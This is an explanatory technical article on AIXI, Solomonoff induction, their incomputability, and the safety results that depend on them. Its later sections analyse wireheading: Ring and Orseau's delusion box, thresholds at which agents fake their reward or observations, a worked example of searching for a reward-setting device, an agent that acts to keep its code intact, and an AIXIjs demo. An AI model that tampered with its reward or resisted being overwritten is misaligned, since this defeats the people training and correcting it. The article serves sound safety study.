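# AIXI safety results and their dependence on incomputable Solomonoff induction

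## AIXI, Solomonoff induction and what a result can depend on

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of how to predict data from an unknown source with the theory of rational choice over a sequence of decisions. An AIXI agent initially assumes only that some computer program could produce its surroundings. It gives every such program a weight, with more for shorter ones, drops the programs that its experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No computer can run AIXI because its prediction step is incomputable, meaning that no program that always finishes can calculate the right answer.

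Since about 2011, safety researchers have proved or argued that AIXI and its relatives seize control of their own reward signal, that a bad starting belief can cripple them, that they cannot represent themselves as part of the world, and that some versions are safe under stated conditions. Nobody can build the agent these results describe. Whether the results carry over to agents that people can build depends on what each proof uses, and working that out requires the definitions.

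### The agent and its environment

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the standard framework. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a signal from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ records all actions and percepts before step $t$.

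A policy $\pi$ maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment $\nu$ maps the history and the latest action to a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for each possible next percept. The symbol $\mu$ denotes the true environment.

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error) assumes that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and it tends to assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter's setting drops both assumptions. An action at step 3 may affect the percept at step 3,000, and some actions may lead to traps that the agent can't escape.

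Rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, so the agent discounts them. A discount function assigns each step a weight $\gamma_t$, and the weights from step $t$ onward have a finite sum $\Gamma_t$. Under the most common choice, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, say, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as a reward now. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from the present history onward:

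$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu$ is the average over everything that could happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The best achievable value, $V^*_\nu$, obeys a recursive formula named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) = \max_{a}\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h_{<t}a)\big(\gamma_t r + \Gamma_{t+1}V^*_\nu(h_{<t}ae)\big).$$

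Under this formula, the best action is the one with the highest average of immediate reward plus the best value from there on. The agent could calculate this action if it knew $\mu$, but it does not.

### A Bayesian agent with two hypotheses

A Bayesian agent that does not know its environment keeps a list of candidate environments, called its hypothesis class. It gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, averages the candidates into a mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$, and plans as if the mixture were the real environment.

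Suppose such an agent faces two levers. The steady lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The new lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 if the environment is generous and 1/4 if it is stingy. The class contains only these two environments, and the steady lever behaves the same in both. Let the generous environment have prior weight 0.6 and the stingy one 0.4, and let the agent look only one step ahead for now.

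The steady lever has an expected reward of 0.5. The new lever has $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$, so the agent pulls that one. Say it pays 0. A zero had probability 1/4 in the generous environment and 3/4 in the stingy one, and Bayes' rule gives

$$w(\text{generous} \mid 0) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.15}{0.45} = \frac13.$$

The new lever's expected reward falls to $\frac13\cdot\frac34 + \frac23\cdot\frac14 = \frac{5}{12}$, or about 0.42, and the agent switches to the steady lever. It never switches back, because the steady lever behaves the same way under both hypotheses and pulling it doesn't change their weights. If the environment is generous, the agent loses a quarter of a point per step forever, even though its forecasts for the steady lever are exactly right.

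Planning further ahead helps, up to a point. With the weights at 1/3 and 2/3 and three pulls left, testing the new lever again and then playing as well as possible is worth about 1.47 points, against 1.50 for staying with the old lever. With four pulls left, the test is worth 2.01 points against 2.00, so the agent tests the new lever. A reward maximizer therefore explores, without any bonus for curiosity, when it expects the information to bring in more reward than the test gives up.

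But the agent stops testing once it considers the generous environment unlikely enough. Give it an endless future with $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $p$ be its current weight on the generous environment. A test lowers its expected reward now by $\frac14 - \frac{p}{2}$. At best, the test would reveal the truth, which would add $\frac{p}{4}$ to the expected reward of each later step, and the later steps together count nine times as much as the present one. Testing therefore cannot be worthwhile once $p$ is below 1/11. Three zeros in a row bring $p$ down to 1/19. In a generous environment this has a chance of 1 in 64, so at least one such agent in 64 gives up the better lever for good. This happens even though the agent's class contained the truth, with more than half the prior weight, and a person can do every calculation by hand.

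### Solomonoff's prior

The lever example leaves open where the hypotheses and weights should come from when the agent knows nothing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces AIXI's answer to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest. Solomonoff made both maxims precise using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

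Feed the machine an endless series of fair coin flips as its program and watch what it prints. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

$U$ is the universal machine and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which $x$ is complete, so its longer continuations are not counted again and no program in the sum is the beginning of another. For any such set of programs, the weights $2^{-|p|}$ total at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with a picture in which each string of length $\ell$ corresponds to a slice of the unit interval of width $2^{-\ell}$, and the slices cannot overlap.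 For example, the slices for the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

Some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1. A probability assignment that allows this is called a semimeasure.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. It is small for a million zeros, and close to a million for almost every record of a million coin flips. It also gives a second way to write Solomonoff's prior $M$, which Leike explains is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over every source whose probabilities a program can approach from below. The weights are proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of the source $\nu$. The coin-flipping machine and the agent at the levers therefore both use Bayesian mixtures,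 but over different hypothesis classes. Changing the universal machine would change which programs are short, but according to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), the resulting priors differ only by a constant factor.

Leike gives a short argument that limits how many mistakes $M$ can make on deterministic sequences. Suppose a program of $n$ bits generates the data. Then $M$ assigns a probability of at least $2^{-n}$ to every initial segment of the true sequence. Each time the predictor predicts the wrong symbol, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most $n$ times, because the probability never drops below $2^{-n}$. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

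The argument needs only a lower bound that holds for every Bayesian mixture, which is that the mixture assigns any data at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ assigns. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the corresponding bound on loss for any countable class of predictors. If the loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of predictor $i$ by more than $-\log w(i)$.

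Using the universal class makes a predictor more general but also incomputable. Sterkenburg presents a compact version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which each next bit is one to which the predictor gives probability one half or less. The predictor never learns this sequence, so a predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences cannot be computable.

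### The AIXI equation

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. To get an agent, let the programs read the agent's actions as input and print percepts. The universal mixture for environments is then

$$\xi_U(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $e_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are the percepts and actions up to step $t$, $q$ is a program that serves as a candidate environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the programs respond to and do not try to predict.

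AIXI itself takes one substitution, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes: start from the agent that maximizes expected reward in a known environment and put the universal mixture in place of that environment. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains how the whole model fits on one line. With the discount weights written in, the line reads

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\text{ begins with }e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

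The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of all programs that would produce the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, where $m$ is the last step whose reward counts. The percepts before step $t$ have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong contributes nothing, which has the effect of a Bayesian update. The bracket contains the discounted rewards along one possible future. The sums over $e_t, \ldots, e_m$ average over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ is the agent's best choice at that later step, given what it would know by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action with the highest average. Noisy environments need no extra term, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

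Leike prefers to define AIXI by the Bellman formula, with $\xi_U$ in place of $\nu$, because the one-line version does not correctly maximize expected reward where the semimeasure leaks probability. The two definitions agree where no probability leaks.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI need not converge to optimal behaviour if the universal prior is badly chosen.

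### What AIXI learns, and what it does not

The main positive theorem about AIXI's beliefs is on-policy convergence, where "on-policy" means that it concerns the consequences of the actions the agent actually takes. Leike states it for any countable hypothesis class. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

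with probability 1 when $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. In the long run the agent estimates correctly how much reward its own way of acting will bring.

Like the bound on mistakes, the proof starts from the fact that the mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that under this condition the mixture's forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities. Values are averages of quantities between 0 and 1, so two values differ by no more than the forecasts used to compute them.

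The theorem's one demanding condition is realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Leike considers this a weak assumption for the universal class, since current physical theories are computable and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Sterkenburg is more cautious, because the claim that nature produces only computable patterns is a hard-to-evaluate assumption about the world. In partial support of Leike's view, Solomonoff's prior can predict well even when the assumption fails. A coin whose bias is an incomputable number lies outside the class, but there are computable biases arbitrarily close to it, and the predictions end up nearly right almost all of the time.

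The theorem compares two values of the same policy, and that policy's value may be far below $V^*_\mu$, so none of this ensures that AIXI acts well. Like the agent that gave up on the generous lever, AIXI has only its prior to guide it on actions it never tries. Leike cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that in some computable environments AIXI never approaches the best achievable value, and attributes this to a lack of exploration. The goal seems to matter more here than the mixture, since agents that use the same kind of mixture but pursue information instead of reward do learn what untried actions would bring.

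### What a proof can depend on

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) gave the usual reason for arguing about safety with a model like AIXI. It was the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was specified completely enough for formal argument, so researchers could look for hazards in whole classes of agents before anyone could build one. They granted that the original AIXI is uncomputable, but pointed to finite variants and wrote that the safety results they went on to describe "don't depend on the assumption of infinite computation".

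The article makes that remark about a handful of results, mostly on agents that take control of their own rewards, without going through the proofs. The remark may well be right, but it has to be checked one result at a time, because AIXI combines several assumptions and incomputability is only one of them. A proof about AIXI can draw on five ingredients.

| Ingredient | What a proof gets from it | How to take it away |
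|---|---|---|
| Incomputable mixture | Positive weight on every computable environment at once | Use a small class whose mixture a program can calculate |
| Closure under alteration | A rival hypothesis that fits the whole past and departs from it after a chosen event | Leave the altered copies out of the class |
| Realizability | A floor under the weight of the truth, so that beliefs converge | Put the true environment outside the class |
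| Exact maximization of expected reward | Certainty that the agent takes the top-scoring action, however thin the margin | Let the agent fall slightly short of the maximum, or explore at random |
| Fixed boundary between agent and environment | Actions and percepts as the only contact between the two | Let the environment run, read or rewrite the agent |

A class of environments is closed under alteration if, whenever it contains an environment, it also contains a copy that changes after a specified event, for example by giving zero reward forever. AIXI's class is closed in this sense because programs are easy to patch. If the patch takes $c$ extra bits, the altered copy has at least $2^{-c}$ times the weight of the original program, and no experience before the event can distinguish the two.

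Much smaller classes also have this property, so it is not a consequence of incomputability. One is the class of all environments that run on a finite-state machine with rational probabilities. A program can list these environments, calculate what each predicts and average the results to any desired precision. The class is also closed under any alteration whose trigger a finite-state machine can detect, such as a particular action, because the altered machine is still a finite-state machine. The two-lever class is not closed in this way, because it has no environment in which the new lever works normally until the tenth pull and then breaks.

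One can test whether a result about AIXI depends on incomputability by replacing the universal class with a small computable one, keeping the other ingredients, and rechecking the proof. If every step still holds, the result does not depend on incomputability, and the other ingredients can be removed one at a time to test them the same way. If a step fails, this proof needed the universal class, but the same conclusion may be provable without it.

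On-policy convergence does not depend on Solomonoff induction, since Leike's proof covers any countable class of environments. It requires realizability and the fixed boundary, but not maximization, because it holds for every policy. The abandoned lever example already uses a class of only two environments. Its failure depends on exact maximization, since an agent that pulls a lever at random one time in a hundred keeps collecting evidence and eventually learns which environment it is in. Putnam's argument does depend on the larger class. A program can learn to predict both environments in a class of two, and the impossibility applies only when the class has to include every computable sequence.

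## How incomputable AIXI is and what can be approximated

The sequence that defeats a computable predictor $P$ in Putnam's argument follows a simple rule. If $P(1 \mid z_{<t})$ is the probability that $P$ gives to a 1 after the bits $z_1 \ldots z_{t-1}$, the next bit is

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P(1 \mid z_{<t}) > \tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program can generate the sequence by running $P$ and applying this rule. For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 the probability $\frac{k+1}{n+2}$ after $k$ ones in $n$ bits. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is a 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is a 0. That returns it to 1/2, and the sequence runs 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A predictor that looks for repeating patterns would soon learn to predict this sequence, but applying the same rule to that predictor produces another sequence that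 it fails to predict.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) applies the recipe to Solomonoff's prior $M$. If $M$ were computable, the resulting sequence would be too, and $M$ would have to give every initial segment of that sequence a probability above some fixed positive number. But the recipe ensures that the first $t$ bits have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. If the fixed number is $2^{-1000}$, the two bounds contradict each other by bit 1,001.

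They use a similar argument to prove that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's policy. Then another program could act as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows this policy, and reward 1 forever once the agent departs from it. This environment is in AIXI's class, with some weight $w$. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of its own future reward falls towards 0 and eventually drops below $w$. A different action would then have an expected reward of at least $w$, so an exact maximizer would take it, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates AIXI's policy. The proof works for every universal machine, but it does not cover an agent that tolerates a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, because $w$ may be smaller than $\varepsilon$.

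### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. A program halts if there is a step at which it stops, so running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. A program prints forever if for every $n$ there is a step by which it has printed $n$ symbols, and no finite run can confirm that.

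The hierarchy also ranks functions, by how hard it is to decide whether $f(x)$ exceeds a given number.

| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable ($\Delta^0_1$) | The answer to any requested precision | Expected reward of the next pull in the two-lever problem |
| Lower semicomputable ($\Sigma^0_1$) | Rising estimates that converge to the answer | Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ |
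| Limit computable ($\Delta^0_2$) | Estimates that converge, with no sign of when they are close | Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol |
| Beyond ($\Pi^0_2$, $\Delta^0_3$ and higher) | In general, no estimates that are sure to converge | Solomonoff's prior restricted to programs that print forever |

One can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ for each program $p$ that has printed $x$. The running total is always a lower bound on $M(x)$, but it gives no useful upper bound, since a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$.

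The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is a ratio of two such totals, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and its estimate can rise or fall as the totals grow. Suppose the totals so far are 3/32 and 4/32, so the prediction is 3/4. If a slow three-bit program then prints $x$ followed by a 0, it adds 4/32 to the denominator alone, and the prediction drops to 3/8. If a two-bit program later prints $x$ followed by a 1, it adds 8/32 to both totals and raises the prediction to 11/16. The ratio eventually converges, so Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable.

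No algorithm can approximate $M$'s conditional probabilities from below. Leike and Hutter credit the proof to Sterkenburg. If such an algorithm existed, a program could extend a sequence, for instance with a long run of zeros, until the rising estimates confirmed that $M$ gave 0 a probability above 1/2 of coming next. The program could then append a 1 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet $M$ would infinitely often give the wrong next bit a probability above 1/2. This contradicts the fact that on any computable sequence, the probability $M$ gives to the correct next bit converges to 1.

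The prior in the last row of the table is harder to compute because it counts only programs that print forever. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which no program's estimates converge to this prior.

### Ties between actions

AIXI must also compare actions. With the recursive value, which is given by the Bellman formula, looking further ahead can never lower the expected total reward because rewards are never negative, so a program can approximate the total from below. Dividing this total by the probability of the history gives the value, which is therefore limit computable, as predictions are.

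The difficulty comes when two actions have exactly the same value. Both are then acceptable, but a program that picks the action with the higher current estimate may switch between them forever. Leike and Hutter build an environment in which detecting a tie is as hard as any $\Pi^0_2$ question. In one instance of their construction, the observations first specify a program $n$. Action $\beta$ then gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action $\alpha$ leads to one of infinitely many branches, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and branch $i$ gives a reward of 1 at every step if program $n$ ever prints an $i$-th symbol. The actions tie exactly when $n$ prints forever. An agent that knows this environment, maximizes value exactly and prefers $\alpha$ in ties will therefore choose $\alpha$ exactly when $n$ prints forever, and no limit-computable policy can do that for every $n$.

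If $n$ stops after 20 symbols, however, the two actions differ in value by only about one part in a million. An agent that accepts a small shortfall can ignore such gaps by keeping its current choice until the estimate for a rival action is ahead by some margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, a tie no longer makes the agent switch. If the margins shrink from step to step, the total shortfall stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$. Near-optimal AIXI with the recursive value is therefore limit computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ may shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate, so the restriction to near-optimality is minor.

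It is less clear whether exact AIXI is limit computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) and its journal version both state in their abstracts that it is not, but the bounds in their tables do not establish this for AIXI with the recursive value. The upper bound places exact AIXI in $\Delta^0_3$, one level above limit computable. The lower bound shows that for some universal machines AIXI must solve problems as hard as the halting problem, which a limit-computable policy could also do. The environment with the engineered ties does not resolve the question, because it is only one of many in AIXI's mixture and the others may break the tie.

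### A value that counts only endless histories

The abstract's statement does hold for some universal machines under the older iterative definition of value. The one-line AIXI equation uses this definition. It adds up the rewards to a last step $m$ and weights them by the probability of a history that reaches $m$. For an endless future, $m$ goes to infinity, so a history that breaks off at any point contributes nothing, and the rewards the agent has already collected in it are not counted.

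Suppose action $\alpha$ gives reward 1, after which the environment produces no more percepts, while action $\beta$ gives reward 0.01 and then 0 forever. Action $\alpha$ has the higher expected reward, but its iterative value is 0, so the iterative agent takes $\beta$. Leike and Hutter write that the iterative value function "conditions on surviving forever".

The iterative value also makes the agent harder to approximate. Suppose action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever, and action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as program $n$ keeps printing, after which no percept arrives. Under the iterative value, $\beta$ is worth 1 if $n$ prints forever and 0 if it ever stops. Leike and Hutter choose a universal mixture that gives an environment of this kind so much weight that the values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8. An agent that may choose any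 action within 1/9 of optimal must still choose the better one, so accepting near-optimal actions no longer helps. Under the recursive value, each symbol that $n$ prints adds a little to the value of $\beta$, and the estimates rise and converge.

The iterative agent has this problem only when its future is endless. If it has a fixed lifetime and does not discount, the 2015 paper shows that its near-optimal version is limit computable too. The results for discounted, endless futures are these:

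| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | At most $\Delta^0_3$; never computable; limit computability unsettled | Limit computable; not computable for some universal machines |
| AIXI, iterative value | At most $\Delta^0_4$; not limit computable for some universal machines | At most $\Delta^0_3$; not limit computable for some universal machines |

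### An agent that knows its environment

The first row of the table separates the difficulty of planning from that of learning. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, a program can plan almost optimally by looking a finite number of steps ahead and ignoring the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything beyond the next 51 steps accounts for less than half a percent of the value. With two actions and two percepts, there are $4^{51}$, or about $5 \times 10^{30}$, possible futures of that length. No real machine could search them all, but the calculation is finite. Only exact ties in value between actions keep the perfectly optimal policy from being computable in general.

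The same holds for a Bayesian agent whose mixture is computable and loses no probability, such as one over the finite-state environments described earlier, because the mixture is itself a computable environment. Near-optimal AIXI is therefore incomputable because of its universal mixture, and exact maximization adds a further difficulty. AIXI's incomputability also puts it outside its own hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that an environment containing another AIXI agent is not lower semicomputable. Reflective oracles offer a way to avoid this problem.

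### No bound on the wait

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approach it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit computability as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". The requirement is weak because the user can stop the program at any time and read off an answer, but cannot tell how good it is.

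A better analysis could not supply the missing guarantee, because a function that is limit computable but incomputable has no computable bound on the waiting time. If a program could calculate how long to run the approximation to reach any given accuracy, running it for that long would compute the function. Hutter concedes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that convergence is extremely slow and has no direct practical use.

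A program that approximates AIXI may still be far from its limit when someone deploys it, so a safety theorem about AIXI applies to the program only if the proof also works for the unfinished approximation. Practical versions such as Monte Carlo AIXI avoid waiting for convergence by using much smaller hypothesis classes.

### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is limited to programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. To exclude programs that inflate their estimates, AIXItl accepts only those with a formal proof that their estimate never exceeds the true expected reward under the universal mixture.

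Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every string of a fixed length $l_P$, checks whether it is a valid proof of this kind, and keeps the corresponding programs of at most $l$ bits. At every step it runs all of them on the history so far, sets the estimate to zero for any that exceed the time limit $t$, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The setup takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, and each later step takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$. With $l = 100$, each step takes about $10^{30}$ times as long as running a single program.

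Hutter's optimality theorem covers exactly these candidates. AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The theorem compares provable estimates, so the program AIXItl follows may not be the one that performs best. For example, if one program's actions are worth 0.9 but it can justify an estimate of only 0.2, and another's are worth 0.5 but it can justify 0.4, AIXItl follows the second. Hutter also points out that a program's estimates may be sound but have no short enough proof, or no proof at all. Since AIXItl may change programs at every step, each program must be able to continue a strategy that another began.

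Leike shows that the reliance on proofs can disable the agent. Leike modifies the universal machine so that at step $k$ it first spends $k$ steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the search succeeds, the machine prints a reward estimate of 2, which is impossibly high. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the modified machine behaves exactly like the original. But a proof that some candidate program never overestimates its reward would also prove that the search never succeeds, and by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If AIXItl uses this machine and Peano arithmetic, it therefore accepts no programs, however large its limits.

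Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and proposes running the limit-computable approximation of AIXI for as long as resources allow. That procedure converges to AIXI as resources grow. Hutter had expected AIXItl to converge too, but Leike's example shows that it need not. According to Wyeth and Hutter (2025) in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, whether it does depends on the strength of the proof system. They show that the recursive value is lower semicomputable before conditioning on a history, if rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward. Programs can therefore approach the value through lower bounds, which are the kind of estimate AIXItl needs.

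*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes AIXItl's limits on program length and computation time by writing environments in languages whose programs always halt. This allows a larger class of environments, but the agent is still computable, so the diagonal construction applies to it as it does to AIXItl. For each of these agents, there is a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent follows its own policy, and full reward forever after the agent departs from it once.

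## Tampering with reward: wireheading and the delusion box

A reward maximizer, computable or not, learns about its task only through the reward it receives. If it can change that reward directly, it can score well without doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces the name to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat to keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users tried to train it to do. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes a similar idea in AIXI's framework.

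### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. An inner environment does what any environment does, and a delusion box sits between it and the agent's sensors. Each action is now a pair, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment answers $a^e_t$ with an observation $o^e_t$, which here includes the reward. The box then runs $d_t$, a small program that the agent wrote, and the agent receives

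$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first, $d_t$ changes nothing. The agent can replace it with any other program, such as one that sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the observation alone. The inner environment does not receive $d_t$ as input, so it never penalizes the agent for tampering. The physical counterpart would be an agent that reprograms the hardware that supplies its reward.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough that $P(DB)$, the probability it assigns to the box existing, is as high as their argument requires. This is a strong assumption for AIXI, which can stop exploring too soon, like the agent that gave up on the generous lever.

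### Four agents

Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent counts the reward it receives, and AIXI is a special case. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 1$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB))\cdot 1$. These bounds favour honesty as much as possible: if there is no box, they credit honest work with full reward and an attempt to use the box with nothing. Even so, the agent uses the box once

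$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 77% if honest work yields an average reward of 0.7, and 99% if it yields 0.99. As long as honest work yields less than the maximum reward, some probability below 1 is enough.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. Its designers define the goal by what the agent observes, so the box can display the shortest series of observations that satisfies the definition. Suppose this takes $k$ steps, and reaching the goal without the box takes $l$ steps. The agent will use the box if $P(DB) > 2^{k-l}$, and may use it at lower values. For a goal that takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, the threshold is $1/128$, or less than 1%.

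The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that the environment contains a box than learning the rest of the environment. If all environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/1,000, the agent should need only about ten mistakes to learn about the box, by the same bound as for Solomonoff's prior. If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-500}$, learning it may take up to 500 mistakes. An agent that has learned about the box but not yet the rest of the world can avoid further mistakes by having the box print zeros.

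This step is not rigorous, because an environment with an unused box produces exactly the same data as one without a box, so the agent can make its early mistakes without learning that the box exists. The agent's incentive to use the box also shrinks as it learns, because an agent that already predicts the inner environment perfectly gains nothing from a stream of zeros.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible by some distant step. It wrote the box's program itself, so a faked observation gives it no information about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, but they argue this only for a version that already knows the true environment and acts to make its history as improbable as possible under the prior. They expect the learning version to behave the same way.

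Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal notation. He also points out that they hold for any probability distribution over histories, however the agent computes it, so they are not specific to AIXI. Replacing the universal mixture with the single most probable model of the environment would leave them unchanged.

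Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that the agent is immortal. They put its code inside the environment, where other processes can overwrite it, and consider a special case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zero. An agent that knows this environment uses the box to get a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original code is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

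### When a search pays

A small example removes the assumption that the agent already believes in the box. Suppose an agent will act for $N$ steps. Honest work pays 0.7 per step. A device that would set the reward to 1 exists with probability $p$, and the agent needs 50 unpaid steps to find out. If it finds the device, it uses it for the remaining $N-50$ steps. Otherwise it goes back to work. Searching is then worth $(N-50)(0.7+0.3p)$ and working is worth $0.7N$, so searching pays when

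$$p > \frac{35}{0.3\,(N-50)}.$$

Over 1,000 steps the threshold is about 12%, and over 10,000 steps about 1.2%. With 166 steps or fewer the agent should not search even if it is sure the device exists, because it would not have time to earn back the 35 points it gave up.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the future is endless and the discount factor is 0.999, the threshold is again about 12%. With a factor of 0.99 or less, a 50-step search is never worthwhile.

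The agent needs only two hypotheses, one with the device and one without, so the example involves no universal prior and nothing incomputable. It doesn't depend on exact maximization either. With $p = 1/2$ and 1,000 steps, searching yields an expected 807.5 points and working yields 700, so even an agent that accepts anything within 10% of the best option would search. The agent does need a positive $p$. If no environment in its hypothesis class contains such a device, it never looks for one. AIXI's class always contains such environments, but they may have too little weight for a search to increase expected reward.

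Aslanides (2016) built a working demonstration of wireheading in AIXIjs, a set of AIXI-like agents that run in a web browser. In the standard set-up, the agent walks around a grid, loses a point per step, and looks for a dispenser that often gives 100 points. Its hypothesis class contains one environment for each place the dispenser might be. For the wireheading demo, Aslanides added a tile that changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly $10^{16}$.

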